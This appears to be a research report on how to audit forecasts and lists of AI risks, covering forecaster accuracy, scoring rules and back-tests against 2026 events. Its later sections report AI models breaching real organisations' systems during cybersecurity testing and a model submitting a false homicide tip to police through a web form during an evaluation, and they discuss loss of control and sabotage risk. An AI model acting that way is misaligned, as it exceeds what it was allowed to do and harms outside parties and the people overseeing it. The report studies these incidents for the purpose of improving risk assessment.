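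Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's typical forecaster beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that these rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not occur. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical forecaster, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. An audit should include both rules as benchmarks.

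The participants underestimated some technologies but overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the specialists' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

More recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI progress, but not always. The first five rows below come from Epoch AI's analysis, the sixth from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the last from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

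| Quantity | Forecasters | Typical forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking tasks), end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding tasks), end of 2025 | Same | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Same | 40% | 40.7% | Very small |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Same | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
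| Americans naming technology as the top national problem, end of 2025 | Same | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard coding tasks), end of 2026 | Expert panel | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| Length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Expert panel | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 | Too low |

The experts expected LiveCodeBench Pro scores to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that level soon after the survey closed in December 2025. One reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three between them. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, possibly on a different set of problems. The forecast was too low by either figure, but a question about a benchmark should name the exact problem set so that forecasts can be checked.

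Respondents to the survey of 421 people that Epoch AI analysed also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk levels in 2025. They gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rises happened. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. Three questions are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy, and OpenAI decided the outcomes. But the respondents were unusually worried about AI, with three-quarters giving advanced AI more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and even they underestimated how soon models would help people build weapons of these kinds.

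Mathematics produced the largest errors. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median member of the institute's panel gave a 60% chance in 2025 that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. If the solution holds up, that forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, although few of the experts can have expected a solution within a year. Asking them for probabilities at several dates would have exposed the error in timing.

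Todd had argued in 2025 that AI would advance quickly, so he has some interest in finding that others were too cautious. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions, found that most were too optimistic. Only one of five settled predictions had come true, and the failures included Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two results are compatible because Todd also finds that AI company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and that things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

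### How forecasters changed their minds in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In February 2026 two of its members graded the predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They later raised the figure to about 75%.

The group's forecasts of future progress moved in the opposite direction. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's forecasts had changed little further and that the group felt "somewhat more confident".

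By 10 November, all the group's members thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attribute the change in forecasts mainly to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate. They calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even using its most aggressive model, the group had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%.

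METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, so the August forecast may have been less wrong than it looks. The revision alone also doesn't show which forecast is better. If the new date turns out to be too early, the August forecast could still prove more accurate.

The larger expert panel changed its views more slowly. In the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

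This record suggests that evaluators should build tests earlier than a panel's median date implies, because AI abilities have often arrived ahead of forecasts. The record is a weaker guide to when harm will follow. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that well-known AI forecasters did much better on technology than on politics and culture, which increasingly affect how AI turns out. A study of about a million forecasts and market contracts found good calibration overall but systematic errors in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had no significant correlation with people's views on existential risk, so a panel's good scores on early indicators don't show that its estimate of the final harm is right.

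### Sealed scores and independent judges

Before publishing its list, the panel should deposit every member's probabilities, reasons and question wording with an outside archive. The organisers could publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Sensitive details would stay private, and auditors could later confirm that nobody had changed the forecasts. Open registration is simpler where secrecy isn't needed. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* already collects forecasts for later checking.

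Panellists will revise their forecasts, so the audit also needs a rule about which version to score. Metaculus fixed a scoring time for the H5 question one week after it opened. Another option is to average the score over the whole period. If a panel gave an event a 5% chance for nine months and 90% for the last month before it happened, its average score would be 0.81. Scoring only the final forecast would give 0.01 and hide that the warning came too late for anyone to build a test.

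The judges should not have served on the panel or proposed a candidate, and they should not see the forecast probabilities until they have decided the outcomes. They should also publish how often they disagreed. If two careful judges disagree on a third of the questions, the wording was too vague for the scores to mean much.

### Rejected candidates and missed risks

Mouynes discusses a lecturer who became famous for predicting a war between the United States and Iran. Most of his hundreds of predictions were wrong or still unresolved, so one success was weak evidence of skill. A scan has the same problem if it keeps only its published list. The organisers should log every candidate they rejected, with its original wording, its scores and the reason for dropping it.

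Checking only a sample of the log can leave recall very uncertain. Suppose a panel listed 20 of 200 candidates, and eight of the 20 later occurred. An auditor follows up a random 60 of the 180 rejected candidates and finds that three occurred. That suggests about nine of the 180 occurred, for a recall of 8 in 17, or 47%. But the true number could plausibly be anywhere from three to about 22, which would put recall between 27% and 73%. At an hour per candidate, one person could check all 180 in about five weeks, which would be worth the effort.

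Auditors also have to look for harms that nobody proposed, and how many they find depends on how hard they search. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had got into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic found that three of its models had compromised the systems of three organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later search of 481 million transcripts. Without these searches, an auditor relying on public reports could have marked the risk as never having materialised.

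Outsiders can't run such a search, so the audit depends on developers reporting what they searched as well as what they found. Auditors should search equally hard for listed and unlisted risks, since closer monitoring of listed species may have made the British list look more accurate than it was. They should also keep the records open for at least a year after each deadline, because some incidents come to light late.

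### Harms that somebody prevented

The organisers should keep a dated record of what developers, governments and evaluators did about each listed risk. It should include the decision, the evidence behind it and what they would otherwise have done. Without this record, an auditor would count a prevented harm as a false alarm.

A panel could also abuse the record by claiming that its warning was the reason every faded risk went away. To guard against this, the auditor should call a harm "possibly prevented" only if an early indicator had already appeared and someone then took a step that could plausibly have stopped the harm. A developer would meet this test if it withheld a model after finding that the model could take over a simulated water network, but a government would not meet it by publishing a strategy.

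Even then, no one can be sure what would have happened without action, so the audit should give a range for precision. If eight of 20 listed risks occurred and three others may have been prevented, precision is 40% if the three count as false alarms, 55% if they count as successes, and 47% if they are left out. Comparing them with similar risks that nobody acted on, if any exist, could narrow the range.

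### Two developments of 2026 against the lists of 2025

The matching rules can be tested on past events. The first case is AI finding weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK was a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures and had survived two years of expert review. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

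The second case is models acting on live websites in ways nobody intended. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to make up tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The instructions ruled out logging in and making purchases, but not submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the police never passed the tip on for investigation and that they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

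| Development | Closest headings from 2025 | Broad match | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI weakens a proposed signature standard | Cybersecurity (OpenAI), cyber offence (EU code) | Yes | No heading mentions cryptography |
| AI acts on real websites without anyone intending it | Long-range autonomy (OpenAI), loss of control (EU code and METR) | Yes | No heading mentions harm caused by testing |

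Read broadly, the lists anticipated both developments. But "cybersecurity" covers topics from stolen passwords to the mathematics of encryption, which need different tests. An evaluator who read the heading in 2025 might have tested whether models could break into a server and learned little about whether they could break a signature scheme. A specific entry on cryptography would probably not have made the short list, because experts had low expectations for AI in mathematics.

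It's also unclear whether the HAWK attack belongs among the harms. Finding the flaw before deployment protected future users, but the same ability could be dangerous if someone used it against a deployed system. Questions written in 2025 would have needed to cover the ability and the damage separately. For example, one could have been whether AI would, by the end of 2026, find an attack that at least halved the key strength of a current or candidate standard, and another whether criminals would use such an attack.

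The lists did better on unintended actions. OpenAI had made long-range autonomy a Research Category. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) gives loss of control and monitoring AI behaviour as priorities. An evaluator who had followed METR's priorities would have been working on a relevant problem, because slow detection was a large part of what went wrong in Philadelphia.

However, the causes were more ordinary than those headings suggest. The false tip followed from loose instructions, and the breaches Anthropic disclosed in July followed from a misconfigured test environment, where the models had internet access but had been told they did not. A panel looking only for models that pursue their own aims could have missed both.

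Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, had judged the risk from misaligned autonomous actions "very low, but not fully negligible". The Philadelphia incident doesn't refute this, because their judgement concerned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, by models in use in the summer of 2025. A tip that ended up as spam falls far short of that threshold. Someone who remembered only the words "very low" could easily count the judgement as a failed forecast.

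### How hindsight could mislead

This back-test started with two striking events and looked for headings in the lists that fitted them. This favours the lists because it ignores every listed risk that did not materialise. It could also be unfair to them, since they might have described other events exactly. A proper back-test would use a fixed rule to collect all the serious AI developments of 2026, without consulting the lists, and then check every item on the lists against those developments.

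Knowing the outcome also changes how people read an old entry. "Loss of control" now brings to mind a model filling in a police form, but few readers in 2025 would have pictured that. A language model trained on news from 2026 can't reliably stand in for a panellist from 2025 either, because it may draw on later events.

Auditors could measure how generously their judges match developments to the scan's list by mixing invented developments with real ones, without telling the judges which are which. Suppose the judges matched eight of ten real developments to the list, but also seven of ten invented ones. The list's headings would then be so broad that the eight matches would be almost no evidence of foresight. If the judges matched only one of the invented developments, the list would deserve much more credit.
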